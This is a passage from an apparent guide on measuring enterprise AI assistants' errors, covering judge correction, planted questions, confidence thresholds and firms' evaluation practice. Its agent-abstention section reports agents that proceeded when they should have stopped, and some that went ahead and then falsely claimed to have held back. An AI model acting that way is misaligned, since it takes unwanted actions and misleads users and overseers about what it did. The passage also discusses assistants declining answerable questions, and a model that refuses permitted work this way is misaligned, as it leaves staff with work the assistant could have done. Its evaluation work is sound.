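| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 90.9% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 73.7% | 65.5% |

A firm needs to compare the same model on the same questions with one setting changed. In one such experiment, GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort wrote an average of 14 tokens of reasoning instead of 204, and its failures on a single try rose from 2.2% to 5.1%. Gemini 4 Neon cut its reasoning by more than 90% and lost no accuracy. A firm therefore can't know whether a faster setting reduces accuracy until it tests its own model. The experiment did not score fluency, so it can't show whether the answers stayed fluent when failures rose.

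On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it failed only sometimes. Repeating a question reveals inconsistent answers, and testing close variants of it reveals weaknesses that a single wording would miss. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A reference set with only one of the other three would have made most of the models look reliable.

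The percentages do not apply to office work, because the researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, and visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The 16-try measure also magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on all 16. The measure is a good warning signal, but a firm should report it next to the ordinary error rate, which is closer to what users experience. Asking 300 questions four times gives much weaker evidence than asking 1,200 different questions.

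### Plant questions that have no answer

The assistant's readiness to guess is easier to test directly. The firm can write questions that its documents do not answer, or remove the document that answers a question from a test copy of the collection, and then count how often the assistant answers anyway.

Do Rosario and colleagues collected 1,000 web documents to match 1,000 factual questions, then found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer to the matching question. They kept those 18 questions as "canaries" and put the full set to three commercial products three times.

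| Product | Right, as a share of answers given | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI's retrieval service | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| Google's retrieval service | 97.0% | 98.1% |

A buyer who compared only the middle column would have seen three nearly identical products. The last column is based on only 18 questions, so the difference between the two lowest rates may be due to chance. The researchers' employer owns one of the products. Google's service ran a small model at its lowest reasoning setting, so its result is weak evidence of how larger Gemini models would perform.

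Google's service answered 53 planted questions, and 33 of those answers were still factually correct because the model had learned the facts in training. Training is unlikely to help with a firm's own hotel limit, which was probably not in the model's training data. A test built on public facts therefore understates how often answering such questions produces errors at work.

The results depend heavily on how difficult the planted questions are. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) describes a way to generate test questions from a firm's own document store. In tests that paired questions with five irrelevant documents, two of three models recognised that the answer was missing more than 99% of the time, and the third, GPT-5-nano, did so 94% of the time. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025), agents had to search a large collection of business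 records themselves, and they recognised between 6% and 64% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) found that the strong models of the time often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the documents were insufficient.

Good planted questions are close to ones the firm's documents answer, but are not answered there. If the policy covers taxis in Germany and France, the firm can ask about Spain. It should mix these with similar questions that the documents do answer, because an assistant that declines everything would pass a test made up only of unanswerable ones. In trial runs by Do Rosario and colleagues, a third of the CustomGPT.ai product's failures were refusals when the answer was in the retrieved text. The firm also needs to review the planted questions regularly, since a new policy on Spain would make that question answerable.

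### Correct for an imperfect judge

The share of answers that an AI judge flags is not the error rate. The correction needs two figures, which the firm gets by comparing the judge with experts on the same answers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of answers without an error that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged answers consist of wrong ones that the judge caught and right ones that it flagged by mistake, so

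flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.96 flags 8% of answers, the true error rate is 0.04/0.66, or about 6.1%. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge has flagged about 42 of the 61 wrong ones and 38 of the 939 right ones.

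Suppose an update makes the prose smoother without changing the error rate, and the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.50 because judges tend to rate confident, polished text more highly. The judge will flag about 6.8% of answers. If the firm doesn't notice the drop in sensitivity and applies the old correction, it will estimate an error rate of 4.2% and report an improvement that never happened. The same drop can hide a real decline in accuracy, since the true error rate could rise to 8.7% while the judge still flagged 8% of answers. The firm therefore has to recheck the judge against experts for every version.

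Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that it stays valid when the proportion of right answers changes. To show this, they assume that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it.

Fiedler (2026) found a case where that assumption fails. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two judges graded answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying a single correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did considerably better with Qwen's. A method that used separate expert checks for each model correctly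 put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler therefore advises reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and drawing a weaker conclusion when they are low or differ between models.

The formula also adds uncertainty, because the firm estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of expert checks. Suppose the true error rate is 6%, experts check 400 random answers and find 24 errors, and the same judge grades 5,000 more. The margins below come from standard formulas, including the one Lee and colleagues use.

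| Method | 95% margin around the 6% estimate |
|---|---|
| Expert checks alone | ±2.3 points |
| Judge's verdicts, corrected with the formula | ±3.5 points |
| Expert checks, adjusted by the judge's verdicts | ±1.9 points |

Adding 5,000 judged answers makes the estimate less precise if the firm uses the simple correction. Errors are rare here, so a small uncertainty about how often the judge flags correct answers outweighs almost every other source of uncertainty. PPI++, the method in the bottom row, starts from the error rate the experts found. It raises that rate if the judge flags a larger share of answers in the large sample than in the sample the experts checked, and lowers it if the share is smaller. It was also the method that got the direction right in Fiedler's biology test.

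No formula can correct for an AI judge whose findings are never used. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had noted a suspected fault in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never read those notes. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Before relying on such a gate, a firm should test it with answers known to be wrong and check whether it raises an alert.

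### How many answers to check

For two separate random samples, the number of checked answers needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new error rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Change in error rate | Checked answers per period |
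|---|---|
| 4% to 5% | about 6,740 |
| 4% to 6% | about 1,860 |
| 4% to 8% | about 550 |

Checking 1,860 answers at five minutes each takes 155 hours. A firm that checks only 100 answers a month will probably miss a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6%, which is a 50% increase. If the AI judge from the example did the checking instead, the firm would need about 6,100 answers per period, even if it knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly.

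A firm can detect some changes with smaller samples. Running both versions on the same reference set can reveal a two-point rise in the error rate with a few hundred questions, as long as most answers stay the same. Planted questions can require even fewer, because an update that makes the assistant more willing to guess may greatly change how it answers them. About 30 per version are enough to detect a fall in abstention from 90% to 60%. Neither method measures the error rate on live questions, so a small firm might use them to decide when a large live sample is worthwhile.

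Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A firm that tests monthly at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. It should confirm any alarm with a fresh sample before acting on it.

### What tickets, edits and complaints can tell

Firms already collect signals that might reveal errors without any extra checking. Each of them can also move for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

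| Signal | What it can catch | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened tickets | Answers that failed when the user tried them | Users who give up, or who open a new ticket instead |
| Edits to drafts | Errors that the reviewer recognised | Reviewers' habits, and the time they have |
| Complaints | Errors with a visible cost | Refusals, slow replies and unwelcome but correct answers |

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports of harmful content and the rate measured by sampling. Harmful content is usually easier to recognise than a wrong notice period, so user complaints may be an even poorer guide to how often an assistant gives fluent but wrong answers.

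A firm can measure how many errors its reopened tickets miss by having experts check a random sample of answers. If the experts find 60 wrong answers and only 6 of them led to a reopened ticket, tickets catch about 10% of errors. Like the share that reviewers catch, this share can fall after an update, so a steady number of reopened tickets does not prove that the error rate is steady. Tickets and complaints are still useful for finding individual mistakes quickly and for choosing which topics to sample more heavily, but they should not be used to estimate the error rate.

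### When to call a change a trade

The firm should decide before testing how large a rise in errors would matter and how small a loss of fluency it would ignore. It can then call a change a silent trade if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Both versions answered the same questions, and the log confirms that nothing else changed.
2. Expert checks show a higher error rate in the new version, by at least the amount that matters, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.
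3. Fluency or speed improved, or any loss was smaller than the firm had agreed to ignore.
4. The additional wrong answers carried no expression of doubt, and nobody told users to expect more errors.

Other results call for other conclusions.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Errors rose, but users received a clear warning | An open trade |
| Errors rose, and both fluency and speed got worse | A general decline |
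| Errors rose in live traffic but not on the reference set | Cause unknown; check for new kinds of question and changed documents |
| The assistant answers more planted questions, but the error rate shows no clear rise | More guessing; check a larger live sample |
| A small sample shows no clear rise | Unproven, which is not the same as no trade |

The update raised the number of wrong answers from 20 to 30 out of 500, a rise of two percentage points. Suppose the firm had decided that a one-point rise would matter, and a second run confirmed the increase. Suppose also that readers preferred the new version in 56% of 400 pairs, and the 13 new errors sounded as sure as the old right answers. The firm can then call the change a silent trade, at least for the kinds of question in its reference set. If the supplier had also replaced the document index that week, the firm would first have to run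 the new model with the old index to find out whether the model caused the increase.

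## When should an assistant decline to answer?

An assistant that declines the questions it would probably get wrong makes fewer errors but leaves more work for people. Deciding when to decline requires a confidence score for each answer and a threshold below which the assistant declines or escalates. Both need checking after every update, because answers given with 90% confidence by a new model may not be correct as often as those given with 90% confidence by the old one.

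### Four ways to obtain a confidence score

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. Multiplying these probabilities, or averaging their logarithms, gives a score for the whole answer. This needs no extra model calls, but some providers don't release the probabilities. The score also measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the fact is. If a model gives "€150 per night" a probability of 50% and "150 euros a night" 40%, each answer looks doubtful, even though both state the same limit and their combined probability is 90%.

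The model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This takes only a few tokens and works with any provider, but some models do it far better than others. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, collected these confidence statements on SimpleQA. With GPT-5, a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

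Another method asks the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their software puts answers with the same meaning into one group, whatever their wording, and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each meaning, which the share of answers in its group can estimate. Ten answers that all give a hotel limit of €150 score 0. If five give €150, three €120 and two €180, the score is 1.03, and ten different limits give the maximum of 2.30. The firm pays for ten answers and the comparisons between them, so it may want to keep this method for high-stakes questions.

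A separate checker, such as a small model trained on graded answers, can estimate the chance that an answer is right. It needs an extra model call and a supply of graded answers, and it may not work on new subjects. Wu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, along with a component that predicted its chance of success. On hard mathematics problems, the predictions were off by about 6 percentage points on average. On SimpleQA they were off by 67 points, although they still ranked right answers above wrong ones 73% of the time.

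All four methods can miss an error that the assistant makes consistently. If the search returns last year's travel policy, the assistant may assign high token probabilities to the outdated hotel limit, state it confidently, and repeat it in all ten answers. A checker that reads the same page may also approve it. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to arbitrary errors, which change from one try to the next.

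Models often repeat their errors. When Kalai and colleagues had models compare two of their own answers, about a third of GPT-5's errors and two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's remained. Catching these errors takes information from outside the model, such as a date check on the retrieved page or an expert who knows the current policy.

A confidence score that covers only what an answer states can also miss omissions, because every statement in an incomplete answer can still deserve high confidence. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts in answers to questions about software code, and its score on that test fell by 14 points.

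### How to tell whether the scores are any good

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions from a firm's reference set and attaches one of five confidence scores to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 376 | 94% |
| 88% | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| 75% | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| 60% | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| 40% | 80 | 24 | 30% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Here it is about 5 percentage points. A low calibration error doesn't make confidence scores useful. The assistant is right 76.5% of the time overall, so if it stated 76.5% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell from the scores which answers to withhold.

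The Brier score also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of

(confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so lower scores are better. The assistant in the table scores 0.145. Stating 76.5% every time would score 0.180, so its confidence carries some information.

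The next table shows what happens if the assistant answers only above a given confidence.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Coverage | Error rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| 88% | 65% | 7.4% | 11.4% |
| 75% | 80% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| 60% | 92% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

A curve of error rate against coverage helps a firm interpret an update. If the new version has 92% coverage and an error rate of 17.9%, it lies on the old version's curve, and the firm could have had the same result by lowering the threshold. If it has 80% coverage and an error rate of 16%, it makes more errors than the old version did at the same coverage, so either its answers or its confidence scores have become worse.

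### Setting the threshold

Without escalation, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*), where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *L*. Escalation adds a cost, *c*, because someone has to wait and someone else has to deal with the question. Declining then earns −*c* instead of 0, so the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right, *p*, satisfies

p > (L − c)/(1 + L)

With *L* = 9, the threshold is 0.90 if escalation is free and 0.85 if it costs half a point.

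This formula gives no credit for what happens after the escalation, which suits an assistant that merely tells the user to look elsewhere. If a personnel officer answers the question and is right with probability *h*, escalating earns *h* − (1 − *h*)*L* − *c*, and the rule becomes

p > h − c/(1 + L)

The table shows how much difference a reliable colleague makes.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Free escalation, no answer | Escalation costs 0.5, no answer | Escalation costs 0.5, colleague is right 97% of the time |
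|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 72% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 84.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 85% | 92% |

A firm that ignores its staff's answers will set the threshold too low. Firms should also set separate thresholds for topics where errors do different amounts of harm.

These thresholds work only if the assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy. In the 1,000-question example, suppose a wrong answer loses 9 points, escalating loses 0.5, and the colleague's answer earns no credit. The threshold is then 85%, so the assistant answers the 250 questions on which it states 88% confidence. It gets only 200 of them right, which is 80%, and loses 250 points overall, twice the 125 it would have lost by escalating them.

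Confidence scores that are too low also do damage. If answers marked 80% were right 95% of the time, answering would earn half a point per question, but the assistant would escalate and lose half a point.

The firm can fix this by replacing each stated score with the share of right answers it has measured, so that 88% becomes 80%. That takes a fair number of graded answers. With 250 in the group, the margin of error is about five points, which is barely small enough to show that the group is below the threshold. An update can immediately make the correction obsolete.

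### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set the threshold from graded questions, and they work even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. The original form returns a set of possible answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An assistant that forwards requests to departments could act alone when the set contains one department and ask a person when it contains several.

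For an assistant that writes its own answers, the firm can use a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It chooses the lowest threshold at which

(errors + 1) / (graded questions + 1) ≤ target error rate

and an abstention is not an error. With 1,000 questions and a target of 8%, the formula allows 79 errors. In the example, the assistant makes 74 errors if it answers at 88% confidence or above, and 119 if it also answers at 75%. The firm therefore sets the threshold at 88%.

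The expected error rate on new questions is then at most 8%, averaged over the sets of graded questions the firm might have drawn. This guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the assistant then has to decline more questions. If the scores carried no information, it would have to decline most questions to stay within the limit.

The limit applies to all questions together. In the example, the error rate is below 8%, but 11.4% of the answers given are wrong. The error rate can also exceed the limit on individual topics. It could be 5% on routine questions and 35% on questions about dismissal, and still average 8% if a tenth of all questions are about dismissal.

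The guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same mix as the graded ones. If the share of dismissal questions doubles to 20%, the overall error rate rises to 11%. Reweighting the graded questions corrects for this, as it does for live samples. It does not help when the travel policy changes and confident answers that were correct become wrong. The firm then has to update its answer key, grade the assistant again and reset the threshold, as it must after a change of model.

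### How readily current models guess

Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test shows large differences between models. The models answer difficult factual questions without search tools or documents. According to Jackson and colleagues, they are instructed to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The "hallucination rate" is a share of only the questions that a model did not get fully right, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The table combines the November figures for OpenAI's models with the lowest rates listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

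| Model | Date | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November 2026 | 55% |
| Command A+ | October 2026 | 14% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | October 2026 | 4% |

A low rate can mean that a model declines a lot, so Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models when the test launched in 2025. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54.

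Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The same calculation shows that Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, Carbon would earn about 18 points per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 would lose 130. However, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) notes that Google was offering Carbon only to selected users, so a firm could not simply switch to it at the time.

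Developers can reduce guessing without giving up right answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the guessing rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, so the later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not evidence that guessing increased again.

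Suppliers use the term "hallucination rate" for very different figures. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% by late afternoon. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. A buyer can't interpret any of these percentages without knowing the test questions and the formula used to calculate them.

AA-Omniscience is also a poor guide to how an assistant behaves with retrieval. A model that guesses when recalling facts from memory may still decline when the travel policy lacks an answer, so the firm needs its own planted questions too.

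### Training a model to report its confidence

Wu and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to judge better when to abstain. They first stated a confidence threshold in each question and set the penalty for wrong answers to match, but the model's abstentions hardly varied with the threshold, and it declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

They then had the model state its confidence *p* with every answer, and rewarded it with

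2p − p² for a right answer, −p² for a wrong one

If the model states confidence *p* and its true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. Overstating or understating confidence lowers the average reward, and a better answer still scores higher. Ordinary software applies the threshold for declining afterwards, so the firm can change it without retraining the model.

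On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the trained model ranked right answers above wrong ones 90% of the time, compared with 72% before training and 71% for GPT-5. Its accuracy was 39.5%, slightly above the 36.1% of a version trained only to answer correctly, so the gain in calibration did not reduce accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model on SimpleQA without training it on factual questions. They describe its calibration error as comparable to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that is a low standard. The last column below, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

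| Model | Accuracy | Right ranked above wrong | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 84% | 0.178 | 0.246 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 78% | 0.214 | 0.213 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 66% | 0.327 | 0.250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 56% | 0.436 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 56% | 0.762 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 5.8% | 70% | 0.341 | 0.055 |

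Only GPT-5 clearly beat a constant confidence score. After training, the Qwen model was much better at ranking its answers, which suggests that some of the skill carries over from mathematics to facts. But it answered 6% of the questions correctly and overstated its confidence by dozens of points. A firm that applied an 85% threshold to the model's scores without recalibrating them on the firm's own questions could let through many wrong answers.

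The same work offers an alternative to declining a whole answer. The model attaches a confidence score to each claim, and the interface highlights the doubtful ones. An assistant could then give the hour and the limit for taxi expenses and mark only the 30-day deadline as uncertain. A model trained using the lowest score among the claims scored right claims higher than wrong ones 79% of the time, compared with 74% when training multiplied the scores and 62% without this training. An AI judge decided which claims were right, so these figures are less certain than those for whole answers.

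### Agents that should not act

An agent that books travel or edits files can discover halfway through a task that it should stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair is sound. The other differs by a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. An agent passes only if it completes the sound task and refuses or asks for clarification on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

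The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini completed 90.5% of the sound tasks and held back on 65.4% of the others, while Opus completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. The 17 models averaged 80.6% and 59.1%. Newer models have replaced several of these, including both leaders.

Agents did best when they lacked a suitable tool (67% of pairs passed on average) and worst when sources conflicted (28%). They were no more careful when a task would change something, such as sending money, than when it only required a report. When the problem emerged during a task, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign.

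| What the agent did when it should have held back | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and explained or asked | 59.9% |
| Held back without a clear refusal or question | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The behaviour in the bottom row is rare but particularly dangerous, because the user believes nothing has happened. GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of the runs where the task would have changed something. In another case, seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A confidence score on the final message comes too late to prevent such errors, so the firm needs a check before any step the agent cannot undo.

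Liu and colleagues also compared generations of models. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back correctly more often than older ones, by 13 and 22 points. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models completed more sound tasks but held back less reliably. A firm that counts only finished tasks would see the improvement and miss the decline. Each model attempted each task once, and an AI judge assessed the final messages, so small differences between models mean little.

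### The cost of declining too often

Strict thresholds send people many questions that the assistant would have answered correctly. In the example with 1,000 questions, a threshold of 95% leaves 600 for colleagues, including 389 that the assistant would have got right. At ten minutes each, the 600 questions take 100 hours, about 65 of them for those 389. If the firm doesn't provide those hours, the queue grows, or colleagues rush and make errors.

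*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) shows the trade-off in abstaining by measuring both the share of abstentions that avoided a wrong answer and the share of potential wrong answers that the model withheld. At the 95% threshold, these shares are 35% and 90%. At the 75% threshold, they are 58% and 49%. The stricter threshold stops far more errors, but about two in three of its abstentions are unnecessary.

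In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. But a model can abstain more without giving fewer right answers. While Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the subject in 38.8% of cases, Llama abstained more and hallucinated in 30.0% of cases, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

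A simple instruction to abstain can make a model decline too often. In a small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such an instruction stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering without evidence, but both then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. In *PhantomBench* (2026), the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. A supplier that advertises a low rate of invented answers may therefore be selling a model that declines more questions of every kind.

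A firm can check whether its assistant declines too often by having it answer, in a test, the questions it normally declines. If the threshold for answering is a 90% chance of being right and the assistant gets 95% of these questions right, it is declining too much. The firm should look especially at questions just below the threshold, because an average over all declined questions can hide a group that the assistant answers well.

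*KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model tells users how to find reliable information themselves. Instead of "I don't know", the assistant could reply, "The travel policy doesn't cover taxis in Spain. The travel desk can confirm the rule." This saves the employee a search, so declining is less of a burden and the assistant can do it more often. If the penalty for declining falls from 0.5 to 0.1 points and a wrong answer loses 9, the confidence threshold for answering rises from 85% to 89%.

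<!-- Note for the editor: the supplied pages did not cover semantic entropy or conformal methods. The descriptions of Farquhar and colleagues (2024) and Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) come from general knowledge and need a check before publication. -->

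## What do firms, auditors and regulators actually do?

Checking an assistant with random samples, planted questions or confidence thresholds takes experts' time, and a firm can run one without doing any of this. Few firms publish how they check their assistants, so the most detailed evidence comes from researchers' interviews with the teams that build such systems. Surveys of executives cover many more firms but measure opinions rather than error rates. Most outside rules require a firm to have a procedure for checking its assistant but let the firm decide what error rate is acceptable.

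### How teams check the agents they run

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners who build AI agents. Of the 306 valid survey responses, 86 concerned agents in regular use or in a pilot. About half of these agents serve a company's own employees, and many do the work of an enterprise assistant, such as searching documents or helping sales staff with customer care.

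Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Method | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 74% | 23 |
| An AI judge | 52% | 16 |
| Fixed rules | 42% | 13 |
| Both people and an AI judge | 39% | 12 |

With so few answers, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the sample were random, and it wasn't, because the researchers recruited partly through their own networks and events. Pan and colleagues write that 74% of the agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but their question allowed several answers, so the results can't show which method a team relies on most. Their category also includes checks by end users, who miss many fluent errors. The share of teams whose experts check answers may therefore be well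 below 74%.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. An A/B test could detect an assistant silently trading accuracy for fluency if experts graded the answers for correctness. If the team compares only satisfaction or time saved, the version that guesses more can score better.

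The other five teams had built their own sets, one from scratch with answers labelled by experts and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. The interviews help explain why more teams don't do this:

- Regulated industries offer little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own.
- One supplier of voice agents sets up different tools and dialogue for each client, so no single test fits them all.
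- A team working on insurance approvals learns of some errors only when an approval is late or money is lost.

Only 39% of the surveyed teams that answered had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Without a baseline, a team can count errors but can't tell whether adopting the agent increased them.

The findings on speed are more encouraging. Of 53 surveyed systems, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams didn't need real-time responses. Some agents process requests in hourly or overnight batches. In those cases, a consistency check that adds ten seconds keeps nobody waiting, so speed is no reason to drop it. The pressure to drop checks is greater for voice agents, which have to keep up with human conversation, and probably for chat assistants, whose users are waiting for an answer.

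One team kept older models running next to newer ones because upgrades broke its workflows. Having both available also makes it possible to run the same tests on each and check whether an upgrade traded accuracy for fluency. A firm can't rerun the older version once its supplier has withdrawn it.

### Experts for the doubtful answers, a sample of the rest

All the interviewed teams that used an AI judge also had people review its work. On two of these teams, the judge gives each response a confidence score. Experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. One of the two teams helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatments.

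The random share matters because it is the only part of this routine that can find errors the judge missed. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and the judge marks 1,500 of them as doubtful. Experts check all 1,500 and correct 300 errors. They also check a random 3% of the other 8,500 answers, 255 in all, and find five errors. This suggests that about 2% of the unmarked answers, or roughly 170 a month, are wrong, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 380. Without the random sample, the firm would have no estimate of these errors.

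Now suppose an update makes the assistant's writing more assured, and the judge marks only 500 answers as doubtful. Even with the 3% sample included, the experts' workload falls by more than half, which a manager may mistake for an improvement. If the 1,000 answers no longer marked as doubtful contain 150 errors, about 320 of the confident answers are now wrong. A 3% sample would contain nine or ten errors, up from five before the update, but that difference could easily be chance. The firm therefore needs a larger sample straight after an update, when the judge's scores are least reliable.

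Pan and colleagues describe this routing but don't measure how many errors it catches. They also studied deployments that had succeeded well enough to reach users, mostly in the Americas, so typical firms may check less.

### Scores that nobody acts on

A team can measure its assistant's performance and still change nothing. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, most of whom built products on models they accessed through an API. Their employers ranged in size from fewer than five people to more than 500.

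| Practice | Practitioners, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Collecting user feedback | 17 |
| Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Automated tests of any kind | 13 |
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Documenting and sharing evaluation methods | 6 |
| Actively using an AI judge | 3 |

One participant working on voice control for cars described sessions in which people thought aloud while using the product. Sometimes the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted and believed it had done exactly what they wanted. A thumbs-up from that user would have counted as a success. Another participant, working on legal research, found such simple signals of little use because they can't show which of several specific failures occurred.

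Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, which the researchers call the results-actionability gap. Some feedback was too vague to act on. When a tester found one chatbot patronising, for example, the team could not tell whether to change the prompt, the length of the answers or the order of the conversation. Precise scores could be just as hard to act on, because a low score might come from the model, the search, the settings or a combination of them.

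One participant's team chose groundedness as a shared measure partly because the product managers understood it and objected to it least. The participant then asked colleagues, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" The best answer was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead the firm to withdraw the product. The team therefore had no plan for acting on the errors that groundedness revealed. The measure also overlooks an important kind of error, because it can stay high when the search misses the right document.

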